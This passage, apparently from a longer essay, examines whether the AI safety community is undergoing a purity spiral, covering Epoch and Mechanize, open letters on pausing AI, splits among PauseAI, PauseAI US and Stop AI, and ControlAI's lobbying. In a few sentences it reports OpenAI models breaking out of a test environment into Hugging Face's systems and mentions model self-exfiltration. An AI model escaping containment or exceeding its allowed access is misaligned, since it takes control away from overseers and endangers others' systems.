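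What Epoch's founders told donors is harder to judge. Dickens suspected they had either misrepresented themselves or hired carelessly, and he blamed Besiroglu more than Barnett, but he did not identify a false statement. Sevilla had said in April that he tried to be open as his views changed, though he could not announce every change. If he became more sceptical after a grant arrived, what he had told the donor could have been true at the time. The public record doesn't settle whether Epoch should have told its donors more.

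The evidence best fits a sincere disagreement. Barnett thought that AI could speed up medical research and save people alive today, and that these benefits mattered about as much as the risks. After the launch, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu argued in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that AI will improve gradually enough for developers to notice and correct dangerous behaviour. By then they had a company to defend, so Barnett's posts from 2024 are better evidence of what he believed.

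Larks, another forum user, asked whether Barnett's defenders had set the standard so high that nobody could ever be a traitor. But someone who pretended to support a pause to win a grant would meet that standard, and one commenter said that a forecaster who withheld a report in exchange for a job at an AI company would be a sellout. Elmore needed evidence of similar conduct to call Mechanize's founder a traitor, though not to call the company dangerous.

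### What changed afterwards

Epoch changed its disclosure practice because of FrontierMath, before Mechanize existed. It promised to tell all contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, to publish such arrangements without waiting for complaints, and to contact the FrontierMath mathematicians individually. It continued to work for OpenAI, which had commissioned a set of even harder problems.

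Leong later complained that Mechanize was going straight for automating software engineering, which he considered even more irresponsible than its original plan. Someone defending the choice replied that programming was simply a large and growing share of office work, and that automating it was unlikely to set off a runaway process in which AI improves itself.

Leong had also predicted that Epoch would find it harder to raise money, but its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, kept funding it. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $8.5 million from Coefficient Giving in April 2025, the month of the launch. That grant may have been settled before anyone knew about Mechanize, so the later ones are better evidence. In 2026 Coefficient Giving gave $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres, $600,000 for computing and, in October, another $22.7 million. These total about twice what it had given Epoch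 by April 2024. Coefficient Giving may have asked for private assurances, and neither organisation appears to have announced new limits on what Epoch's staff can do after they leave. But if Coefficient Giving had wanted to punish Epoch for its association with Mechanize, it could have stopped making grants.

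## Public statements as tests of allegiance

Barnett's critics had to work out his loyalties from old forum posts and grant descriptions. Signatures on open letters are easier to check, and four statements since 2023 have given people in AI safety a chance to declare themselves. But the statements asked for such different things that a person could sign one and refuse the next without changing their mind.

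### What a signature meant

The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, and for companies to develop shared safety protocols, according to *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023). More than 1,000 researchers and technologists signed. Leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign and rejected a voluntary pause, according to Cheddar's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts warn*. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* lists the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Elon Musk, among the letter's supporters.

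Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It proposed no measures. TIME reported that the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, often called the godfather of AI. According to the statement's introduction, people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short statement might help. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said many researchers had discussed their fears only among themselves.

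In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists former Trump strategist Steve Bannon among the other signers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures, and the statement's own counter later showed 71,390. Most signers were members of the public, so the total is weak evidence about the AI safety community.

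In the fourth text, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July 2026, AI company employees warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results. They asked the US government to back international work on ways to control the pace. The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it.

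| Text | What signers endorsed | When it would end | Heads of AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A halt to training above the level of GPT-4 | After six months or more | Musk signed, but leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Giving extinction risk global priority | No restriction to end | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed |
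| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence | When scientists and the public agree | No head of a US frontier company signed |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Developing the means to slow AI down | No restriction to end | Amodei signed |

A statement that nearly everyone in a dispute can sign shows outsiders that they share a worry. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 did this well because both supporters of a pause and people who had just rejected one could sign it, but a signature therefore did not reveal which side someone was on. A statement can separate the sides only if it includes something that some people will refuse to sign, which makes it less useful as a show of agreement. The head of a frontier company gave up nothing by signing in May 2023, whereas signing the 2025 statement would have meant calling for a ban on what his company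 was trying to build.

### Tegmark's two camps

The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, used the 2025 statement to sort people into two camps in an October post titled "Which side of the AI safety community are you in?" He described camp A as those who would "race to superintelligence safely". They typically argue that somebody will build it anyway, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so their own company or country should get there first. Camp B would not race, because they expect the result to be uncontrollable, tyrannical or fatal. He wrote that camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments by companies, while camp B tends to favour binding standards like those for medicines.

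Tegmark wrote that members of both camps had signed the extinction statement, but that the new statement "conveniently separates the two groups". He had personally invited the chief executives of all the US frontier companies to sign, and none had. He did not think a person's employer determined their camp, since someone at a leading company had told him that only fear for his career kept him from signing.

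The statement doesn't divide people quite as the camps do. It is about what governments should forbid, while the camps disagree about whether to take part in a race that governments still allow. An engineer at Anthropic could want a ban that applied to everyone, including her employer, and keep her job until it took effect. One commenter, annoyed that Tegmark had overlooked a position like this, thought that people should try hard for global coordination but also invest in safety in case the world rushes ahead, and that a fairly responsible developer should not stop alone.

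Others objected to the wording. A commenter who works at OpenAI thought the statement was too vague to be a basis for law, because nobody agrees on what superintelligence is or what counts as developing it. He also expected a ban to push the work into secrecy, but he encouraged colleagues who agreed with the statement to sign it. Another person, who had signed the extinction statement, would happily have signed this one if it had required only scientific agreement, but did not want such a decision to depend on popular support.

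Tegmark responded to the complaint about vagueness by saying that experts and legislators could work out the definitions once there was political will for a ban. Russell, who signed, read the demand as milder than it sounds. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction* quotes him calling it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a requirement for adequate safety measures. If signers and organisers can understand a sentence differently, people who refuse to sign it can too.

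#### Whether to ask for sides at all

Several readers found Tegmark's distinction useful but disliked his title. One of them wanted people to argue about a specific belief without making it part of their identity. This reader accepted that encouraging factions can be right, but thought that anyone who did so on LessWrong should admit that it reduces the forum's shared capacity for clear thinking.

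A defender of the post replied that polarization was bad, but that the deaths of everyone they loved would be worse. They thought the statement had broken up a confused alliance between people who want to prevent superintelligence and people who don't. They argued that the two groups' plans would have very different results, and that treating them as shades of one opinion could lead to deaths. The defender did not consider people in camp A immoral, but thought that winning sometimes requires shaming people, even if a pleasant forum discourages it. Another comment compared talk of nuanced views on the subject to calling statisticians' denial of the link between smoking and cancer a nuanced view.

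To shame the right people, you have to know which plan they favour, and a missing signature is poor evidence of that. This is a problem even if the defender is right about the danger and good manners should come second. Suppose that 60 of 100 researchers want superintelligence banned and 40 don't. Half of the 60 sign, and the rest dislike a phrase, worry about their jobs or never get round to it. None of the 40 sign. Everyone who signed then supports a ban, but so do 30 of the 70 who didn't, and anyone who treats all 70 as opponents will be wrong about 43% of them.

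People feel more pressure to show allegiance when they are asked in public. In Kim and Zuckerman Sivan's story about the alcohol ban, readers were suspicious of the student who declined the organiser's request to condemn a dissenter. Tegmark's title is a similar question, addressed to every reader. Some people replied by naming their camp, and one said they had just signed. But non-signers also openly gave their reasons for not signing, which suggests the pressure was not very strong, at least on people confident enough to comment.

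One EA Forum user concluded from Tegmark's post that most of effective altruism was in camp A, and so no longer really identified with the movement. Someone pointed to the poll in which more people wanted a pause or a permanent ban than acceleration. The poll had only 39 votes, and the first user replied that the voters didn't represent the movement's money or power. Like Elmore, this user was a strict member moving away from a group that seemed too soft.

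#### Two plans instead of two sides

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, proposes dividing the work into two plans instead of dividing people into camps. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international agreement and build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go as well as possible even if the race continues. A person can work on one and be glad that somebody else is working on the other. The writer, who is pessimistic about making superintelligence safe, thinks Plan 2 gets far more money, so extra effort may do more good on Plan 1, even when it comes from people who have more hope in Plan 2. On this view, most people who want a halt but have doubts about a statement's wording should sign it anyway.

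The post also describes a third type of person, who wants status, has found reasons why their own company must get to superintelligence first, and will find more reasons not to support a halt. Sincere supporters of Plan 2 often work and socialise with such people. The writer worried that asking everyone to choose a side would push the sincere supporters, who might otherwise have supported a halt, closer to the status-seekers.

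One commenter objected that the plans do compete, because someone who isn't trying to stop the race and believes they understand safety better than their rivals will want to go faster. The objection applies to a company that wants to stay ahead so that it can set the rules, but hardly to a charity that develops ways of testing models for whoever builds them. Whether the plans conflict therefore depends on where someone works and what they do there.

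The same commenter doubted that sincere supporters of Plan 2 existed. Another had talked to several and listed their points of disagreement, including how suddenly AI might start improving itself and whether a long pause would become unstable or create a stifling bureaucracy. This commenter thought people could have such disagreements and also be biased by money or a wish to feel important. That is more believable than a clean division between honest people and careerists, but it gives an outsider even less reason to judge anyone by a signature.

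### Who signed the employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* uses wording that people with very different views could accept. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the letter for asking for preparation instead of action, and for using "pace" where earlier campaigners had used "pause". The letter also leaves the worst dangers vague, and he thought no other text could have said more without losing signers. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers...*).

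Some signers wanted more than the letter asked for. Leo Gao of OpenAI called the race deadly and wrote that companies and countries must coordinate to slow it down. His colleague Micah Carroll thought an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban might soon be necessary. Vie McCoy, also at OpenAI, signed but did not want AI to stop and promised to fight a permanent pause. All three asked for the same tools, though they would disagree about when to use them.

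The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the launch-day list, also titled *Pacing the Frontier*. It has 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Joe Carlsmith is on it, as is Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September. Nearly a quarter of the signers (267) withheld their names. Signing anonymously could not raise their standing among colleagues, which suggests that they cared about the request, or at least about adding to the total.

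The letter was less representative of company staff than the headlines suggested. Zvi quotes Andrew Trask's count from the first evening, which compared signatures with each company's staff as listed on LinkedIn. By that count, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or about 4% of the three together. These figures are rough, partly because the Google signers included people outside DeepMind, which makes DeepMind's share look too high. By 2 August the software developer Simon Willison was quoting a total of 1,324 signatories. Even if all of them worked at the three companies, they would be only about 5% of the staff in Trask's count.

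The other 95% did not necessarily disagree with the letter. Some were sales staff or recruiters whom the organisers may never have approached, and Zvi thinks senior people signed at a much higher rate. Signing was also less risky than defying a manager, because Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. An employee's signature was therefore weak evidence of independence, but it still committed the signer, publicly or privately, to the view that the world may need to slow AI down.

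### Whether the demands kept rising

The demands in these statements weakened from March to May 2023, grew stronger in October 2025 and weakened again in July 2026. If outbidding were driving them, each demand should have been stronger than the last. The drafters who wanted company leaders to sign asked for less and got their signatures.

Different organisers wrote the texts, however, so the sequence could hide a spiral within one faction. The fairest comparison is between the two statements from the Future of Life Institute. The first called for a pause of at least six months on any system more powerful than GPT-4. The second called for a prohibition with no end date, but only on superintelligence, so a person who likes today's AI models could sign it and reject the first.

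In a purity spiral, strict members gain by denouncing compromises, so the reactions to the employees' letter are also hard to reconcile with one. Nate Soares of MIRI, one of the strictest people in the field, called it "decent by the standards of 2024" but accused the signers of soft-pedalling. He wanted them to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research runs out of control. He also complained that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of their test environments, while some signers meant machines that replace humanity. Yet he was glad that the statement existed and thanked its organisers. Zvi also welcomed it. He preferred Soares's wording but thought the word "stop" would have driven away many signers.

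Soares's reference to 2024 does show a threshold rising, since he judged the letter by what people ought to be willing to say two years later. But the facts had also changed. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Axios reported that Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally".

Company leaders have since raised their own demands. In September Amodei called for the industry to slow frontier development, and Altman and Musk supported him the same day, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. By 30 November, Amodei wanted the US government to have the power to halt development temporarily, and said Anthropic was delaying the training of a new model by at least six weeks, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Three years earlier, leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft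 and Google had rejected a six-month pause. Leaders might have changed their position because of the break-in, the prospect of regulation or a wish to look responsible. Competition over purity is a less likely reason, because their companies would lose so much by stopping.

A fifth statement comes closer to a test of allegiance. In November 2026, days before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, at least 80 researchers, executives and academics signed what they called the "misanthropic statement". They accused Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for rules that suited it and racing to build AI that improves itself, and concluded that it "is not a safe AI company". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) names Tegmark among the signers, along with the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Tristan Harris of the Center for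 Humane Technology. Anthropic did not immediately respond to the newspaper.

Amodei usually defends Anthropic by arguing that it leads a "race to the top", showing that responsible practices are possible and giving competitors a reason to copy them. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi accepts that this happens but considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate", so he doubts that spreading them justifies joining the race to superintelligence.

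Signers of the earlier four texts endorsed a belief or a policy, and could do so while staying on good terms with friends at Anthropic. It is harder to sign a statement that calls those friends' employer reckless. A refusal is therefore even more ambiguous, since it may come from doubt about the charges or from loyalty to a spouse who works there. But the signers were also addressing investors, whom Tegmark urged to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones". The statement would become part of a purity spiral only if community members started asking one another why they hadn't signed.

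## Splits among groups that campaign for a pause

PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI all want AI companies to stop building more powerful systems, but their movement has split twice over how to campaign. In 2024 two activists founded Stop AI after PauseAI refused to let them break the law. In 2026 PauseAI withdrew its endorsement of the leaders of PauseAI US, chiefly because of their public attacks on individuals. If these splits came from activists competing to appear more committed, the stricter side should have gained standing each time.

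### Whether to break the law

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, two months after the pause letter that inspired its name. It first protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, and its largest funder is now the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter. PauseAI grew into a network of national groups that, under the rules in its *National Groups*, follow a common strategy but adapt it to local conditions. Elmore founded PauseAI US, a separate organisation, and asked EA Forum readers for money in *AMA*. A supporter replied that humanity was unlikely to survive the next five to ten years unless such efforts succeeded.

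Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter took part in PauseAI but wanted to use civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Kirchner and Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. In February 2025, police arrested three of its protesters, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. That September, Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices.

Stop AI also denounced other people who worry about AI. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes how one of its protesters jumped on stage at the Effective Altruism Global conference in February 2025 and called the speaker, Neil Buddy Shah, a "fucking murderer". The protester also insulted the audience. Shah runs a global health charity and chairs Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. On social media, Stop AI has also criticised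 Yudkowsky, who wants AI development shut down.

Stop AI seems to be addressing people who already consider the AI safety community part of the problem, although its turn against apparent allies looks like outbidding. One of its most prominent supporters, Emile Torres, is also a prominent critic of AI safety and has called effective altruism "sort of a cult". A group that wanted standing among AI safety people probably wouldn't advertise that support. Groups that stay within the law also criticise other organisations in the field. ControlAI, which lobbies politicians and holds no demonstrations, spends more than 500 words of its published plan criticising Open Philanthropy.

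### The threats against OpenAI and the attack on Altman's house

In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". Stop AI said that a senior member had renounced nonviolence and assaulted another member, who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. It denounced him and warned the authorities and the AI companies. These remain allegations, and Kirchner, who was still missing in April 2026, has not answered them. Stop AI says it removed both of its founders in 2025. PauseAI US said it had never worked with Stop AI, although Kirchner had helped to organise a PauseAI protest in 2024.

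On 10 April 2026, someone attacked Sam Altman's home with an incendiary weapon. The suspect, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama, allegedly also went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash the glass doors with a chair, and threatened to burn down the building.

His known ties to the campaign groups are slight, though most of the information comes from the groups themselves. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and said he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. He had no role in the organisation and attended none of its events. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. In December 2025 he had written, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." After the attack, PauseAI banned him, and a moderator started deleting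 his messages but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

Stop AI, which also condemned the violence, said he had joined its public forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He was told it would, and he stopped posting several months before the attack.

Neither event shows that competition over commitment caused violence. Moreno-Gama barely took part in either group, so he had little standing in them to compete for. Kirchner's case fits that explanation better, because he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence during a dispute with colleagues, but the suggestion lost him his place in the group he had founded.

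Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has followed both groups for years, instead blames constant talk of imminent extinction, which she told Goldman can radicalise young, anxious people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it would be wrong to blame such acts on the mere existence of campaign groups, and warned that ignoring people's concerns can also push some of them to extremes. PauseAI argues that frightened people will act on their own if they have no peaceful movement to join. Two cases are too few to show which of these effects is larger. If Weiss-Blatt is right, her explanation would apply to any group that sincerely predicts disaster, including one whose members never try to outdo each other.

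### Whether to attack people's character

PauseAI's second split was over what its campaigners say about people. PauseAI told supporters by email that it no longer endorsed the current leadership of PauseAI US. It probably sent the email around the start of September 2026, since a commenter in the LessWrong discussion that followed used 4 September as the line between past and future conduct.

In the email, PauseAI said it was right to point out harmful actions but condemned attacks on people's character, which it considered contrary to its commitment to nonviolence. It also opposed such attacks for strategic reasons, because it thought the AI safety community was beginning to support a pause and wanted to make it easy for people to change sides. It told American volunteers that it still looked forward to working with them.

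Elmore had already defended her harshness on X. She wrote that there was no right way to criticise company staff and their friends, because they were doing wrong and so did not want to hear it. She also denied that she was speaking only for herself. In a comment on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (Da Rui and Fournes, 2026), an appeal for funds by two of PauseAI's staff, a critic quoted her as saying that "my tweets do represent the worldview PauseAI US is trying to evince".

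That critic said he had repeatedly asked both organisations to oppose her attacks on him and others, and that both had refused. In the later discussion, he complained that she had compared him to a defender of slavery after he went to a conference that dozens of LessWrong members also attended. A reader of the exchange defended her, saying they had also taken seriously a friendly remark about AI companies that the critic later said was a joke. Another person had hesitated to join PauseAI's British group because they assumed it approved of Elmore's methods.

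Some people who disliked Elmore's methods also disliked PauseAI's reasoning. Ngo called it absurd to treat attacks on character as a kind of violence, since people need to judge one another's character to cooperate. Others said a campaign must be able to call a company's chief executive untrustworthy if he has broken his promises. One suggestion was that organisations should state what someone did, which anyone can check, and leave judgements of character to individuals. Elmore could then have said what she liked about people under her own name, but not on behalf of PauseAI US.

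The participants also argued about her call for a "Nuremberg trial" of AI developers. Critics saw it as a threat, because the original trials ended in hangings and applied laws that had not existed when the defendants acted. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that asking a court to decide is the civilised alternative to violence, and that existing laws against reckless endangerment might be enough. Another commenter agreed that a trial isn't violence but thought threatening one was a bad idea. Engineers who expect to be prosecuted if the pause campaign succeeds have a strong reason to work against it.

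Money may have influenced PauseAI too. It had operated on less than $600,000 since 2023 and expected to run out of money in October 2026. One commenter suspected that its odd definition of nonviolence came from fear of upsetting large funders, whom PauseAI US had angered. The timing is consistent with this, but the complaints about Elmore's posts began before the cash shortage, and PauseAI could have sincerely agreed with those complaints.

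### The radical flank effect

The radical flank effect is the effect, good or bad, that a movement's radical members have on support for its moderates. Radicals may make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or they may make the whole movement look unreasonable. The policy writer Anton Leicht fears the second outcome for AI safety. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he warns that a popular campaign would expose serious organisations to "association with perceived crackpot protesters".

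*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in all, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, whose description stayed the same, and another group in the same movement, whose description varied. The moderate group won more support when the other group used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence, because participants saw it as less radical by contrast and identified with it more.

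Radical aims did not produce the effect, so demanding a permanent ban on advanced AI would probably not make a six-month pause more popular, but blocking OpenAI's doors might help a group that only holds legal marches. If the result carries over to AI, Stop AI may have helped PauseAI more by leaving than it could have by staying. But the experiments measured opinions just after people read a description, and a real firebombing that dominates the news for a week could have a different effect.

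The contrast also depends on people being able to tell the groups apart. As a simple illustration:

change in support for the moderate group = (share who can tell the groups apart × rise in their support) − (share who can't × fall in theirs)

Suppose people who can tell the groups apart become 2 points more supportive, and those who can't become 6 points less supportive. The moderate group then benefits only if more than three-quarters of the audience can tell them apart.

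PauseAI and PauseAI US had almost the same name, and a commenter on Da Rui and Fournes's appeal said that no disclaimer would stop people from judging each group by the other's conduct. Even Stop AI is easy to confuse with PauseAI. In *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, an EA Forum discussion, one critic says that blockading a company's office makes campaigners look like caricatures of doomsayers. PauseAI forbids illegal protest, so the criticism fits Stop AI better.

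There is less research on AI protest itself. A 2025 report by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, found that most AI safety advocacy had been slow, led by experts and cut off from the wider public. It argued that social movements could put useful pressure on companies and politicians. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report, told Transformer that the climate movement benefited from a variety of tactics because its members agreed on the overall goal. Her argument supports tolerating differences like the one between PauseAI and Stop AI, but it doesn't show how the public responds to either group.

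### Elmore's case for confrontation

Readers on LessWrong summarised Elmore's case as follows. The situation is an emergency, polite criticism is too easy to ignore, and an angry confrontation may be the first step towards changing someone's mind. Naming people also brings in donations and volunteers, and is supposed to move the Overton window, the range of views that people treat as acceptable in public.

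Shapira, who has his own disagreements with Elmore, gave the best evidence for the last claim. He wrote that seeing her go further than anyone else made it easier for him to judge people publicly too. But he already agreed with her about the danger, so his example shows only that she can embolden supporters, not that she can persuade anyone else. Someone asked him for an argument that harsh moral condemnation works, and said that it did not seem to have worked well in animal advocacy. He replied that he had only his own observation.

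The experiments by Simpson and colleagues support Elmore less than they may seem to. She opposes illegal protest, so she does not use the kind of tactics that produced the effect. The researchers also did not test the effect of calling a safety researcher a sellout, which is neither a radical aim nor property destruction. And they measured support among the general public, while the people she confronts are mostly engineers, researchers and donors who know her targets personally.

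A comment on *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* repeats the objection that people who see no danger in AI will keep building it, however many worried colleagues quit. Elmore could answer that she wants to make the work disreputable, which would also deter people who have never worried about extinction. That is possible, but the wider public would probably have to share her view first.

The claim about donations and volunteers would be the easiest to check. PauseAI US could compare its donations and volunteer numbers in the weeks after a public attack with those in other weeks. The comparison would leave out people who stayed away, such as the critic who said he would never give the organisation a dollar while Elmore was there.

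### Outbidding or a disagreement over tactics

The splits look more like disagreements over tactics than contests to be the strictest. Both times, the stricter side lost its place in the larger organisation. In the second split, Yudkowsky, one of the strictest people in the field, took the milder side. He wrote that in PauseAI's position he would be "frantic to sever ties" and would probably change the organisation's name, though he did not endorse all of PauseAI's reasons. In a purity spiral, we would expect someone like him to gain by siding with Elmore.

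The groups do not fall into a single order from lax to strict, and outbidding works best when everyone agrees on what counts as going further. Elmore expelled Kirchner and Reichstadter for wanting to break the law, and PauseAI later disowned Elmore over what she said about people. She was stricter than PauseAI about friendship with company staff and stricter than Stop AI about obeying the law.

PauseAI has hardened its demands a little. It removed the word "temporary" from its call for a pause because some people thought it implied that the technical problems would soon be solved. PauseAI said its position had always been that nobody should race ahead until those problems are solved, and it invited the more than 700 people who had signed the earlier wording to withdraw if they wished. A group trying to look more committed than its rivals would have less reason to offer signers an easy way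 out.

Some campaigners have also been joining forces. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* covers a 2026 protest in London that united people worried about jobs, children, personal data and the arts. One speaker hardly mentioned AI. A movement preoccupied with purity would have struggled to organise a march with such varied concerns.

The best evidence for outbidding is the claim that public attacks bring Elmore donations and recruits. If they do, she has a reason to make more of them, and other campaigners have a reason to copy her. Her break with PauseAI strengthens the incentive in one respect, because she no longer needs a milder partner's approval. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she predicts that effective altruism, if it survives at all, will split into a camp that supports the AI industry and a camp, mostly advocates like PauseAI, that opposes it. If her own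 supporters began to compete over who belonged in the second camp, that would be much closer to a purity spiral than either of the splits so far.

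## Penalties for being too outspoken

Many of the strictest people in AI safety say the community punishes them for being too outspoken far more than it punishes anyone for being close to AI companies. If they are right, most members feel pressure to seem respectable and to stay on good terms with companies and officials. A purity spiral would have to overcome that pressure to start.

### Why policy groups avoided talking about extinction

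Gabriel Alfour (2026), in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, accuses most AI policy groups of hiding what they believe. Alfour devised the lobbying plan of ControlAI, which approaches politicians directly. Before the lobbying began, he writes, many experts warned him that he could not talk to politicians about extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation, and some told him to stick to "current issues". He thinks they misjudged politicians, most of whom had never heard of the danger.

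Alfour's "spectre" is the community's habit of finding respectable alternatives to telling people plainly that AI might kill them. Someone who fears extinction can invest in Anthropic, join a company's safety team, test models, or work at a think tank that rarely mentions it. Each choice is defensible, but Alfour is suspicious that they all avoid alienating friends at the companies. When he was raising money for ControlAI, people repeatedly asked why he didn't do something "less problematic".

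A technical researcher wrote on the EA Forum that policy professionals were "infinitely scared" to mention extinction or a pause. The researcher thought this caution would backfire, because nobody listens to a person who reaches a top position without ever having voiced an opinion.

Groups may also have motives other than fear. A group may ask for more money for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, because it expects officials to grant a small request and refuse a large one. A critic who replied to Alfour thought it was still unclear which approach achieves more. Alfour answered that many people consider it dishonest to work on AI policy because of extinction risk without saying so. This objection applies even if the quiet approach works better.

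### What the lawmakers' signatures prove

Alfour's main evidence is that ControlAI briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers in little over a year and won the support of 112. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza and a co-author report that it had 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. About three staff worked on lobbying Parliament, and they began with no contacts there. Of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI, 48.5% signed its statement. The two writers disclose that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI.

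These figures are good evidence against the experts' advice to Alfour, which was not to raise the subject at all. ControlAI could not expect to persuade half of Parliament, though, because politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more receptive than those who ignore the email. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* reports that an early count of 20 signatures from 60 meetings had already surprised AI safety people.

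The figures are weaker evidence of what the signers believe. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* attributes the concern about extinction to Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads. The signers themselves say only that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and that the UK should deliver the binding regulation it has promised. A lawmaker could agree to this without expecting AI to cause human extinction.

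The critic counted just 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112 names. For comparison, the same discussion cites a parliamentary motion about the dangers of chatbots that 33 MPs had signed. The critic also looked up five of the MPs on ControlAI's list and found only one, Ben Lake, talking about superintelligence. Lake's speech drew heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, which does the kind of testing that Alfour had dismissed as a distraction.

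Gathering signatures also falls well short of passing a law. lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and found it among the fastest at signing up lawmakers, at about 94 a year. But one of the eight, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, persuaded 412 MPs to sign a motion and led to the Climate Change Act of 2008. ControlAI's supporters have so far secured two debates in the House of Lords and proposed an amendment that would let a minister shut down data centres in an emergency.

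In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill banning superintelligence, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. This was much bolder than the campaign statement, so some of the support was more than politeness. It also came two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which may have persuaded people who would have ignored a briefing. The government refused to back the bill, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that such bills rarely become law.

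Alfour has shown that a group can talk plainly about extinction and still be listened to, but not that this does more good than testing models, or that the people who chose quieter work were afraid.

### What company staff can say

Company staff have more obvious reasons to be careful. Tegmark's contact at a leading company feared for his career if he signed the superintelligence statement, but an OpenAI employee replied that colleagues could sign it without harm. Both could be right, since people can stay silent out of fear even if nobody would have punished them. One person who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind recalled "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly. At one point they hardly cared whether they stayed at OpenAI, but they were still afraid of making someone angry enough to fire them.

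In a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind described how large companies generally handle the press. They allow interviews by employees they trust not to produce an embarrassing headline, and their press offices often insist on the right to edit podcasts. An employee who says something inflammatory will probably lose permission to give interviews, and one who keeps giving them against instructions might be fired. Staff can say more if they use jargon, such as "self exfiltration" for a model escaping from a data centre. Nanda considered these limits normal for any large company and thought listeners should take them into account.

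The evidence on whether Anthropic penalizes outspoken staff is mixed. Palisade Research, a non-profit, recently published interviews about the risk of extinction with people who have worked at AI companies, most of whom had already left. Zvi says that AI companies, especially Anthropic, discourage current staff from talking, mainly through cultural pressure but sometimes by refusing permission. People who resign because they are worried are also more likely to want an interview, so the small number of current staff interviewed doesn't prove his point. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has said publicly that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Another Anthropic employee wrote that a worldwide moratorium lasting decades would be better than the present course, and reported saying such things inside the company without much social penalty.

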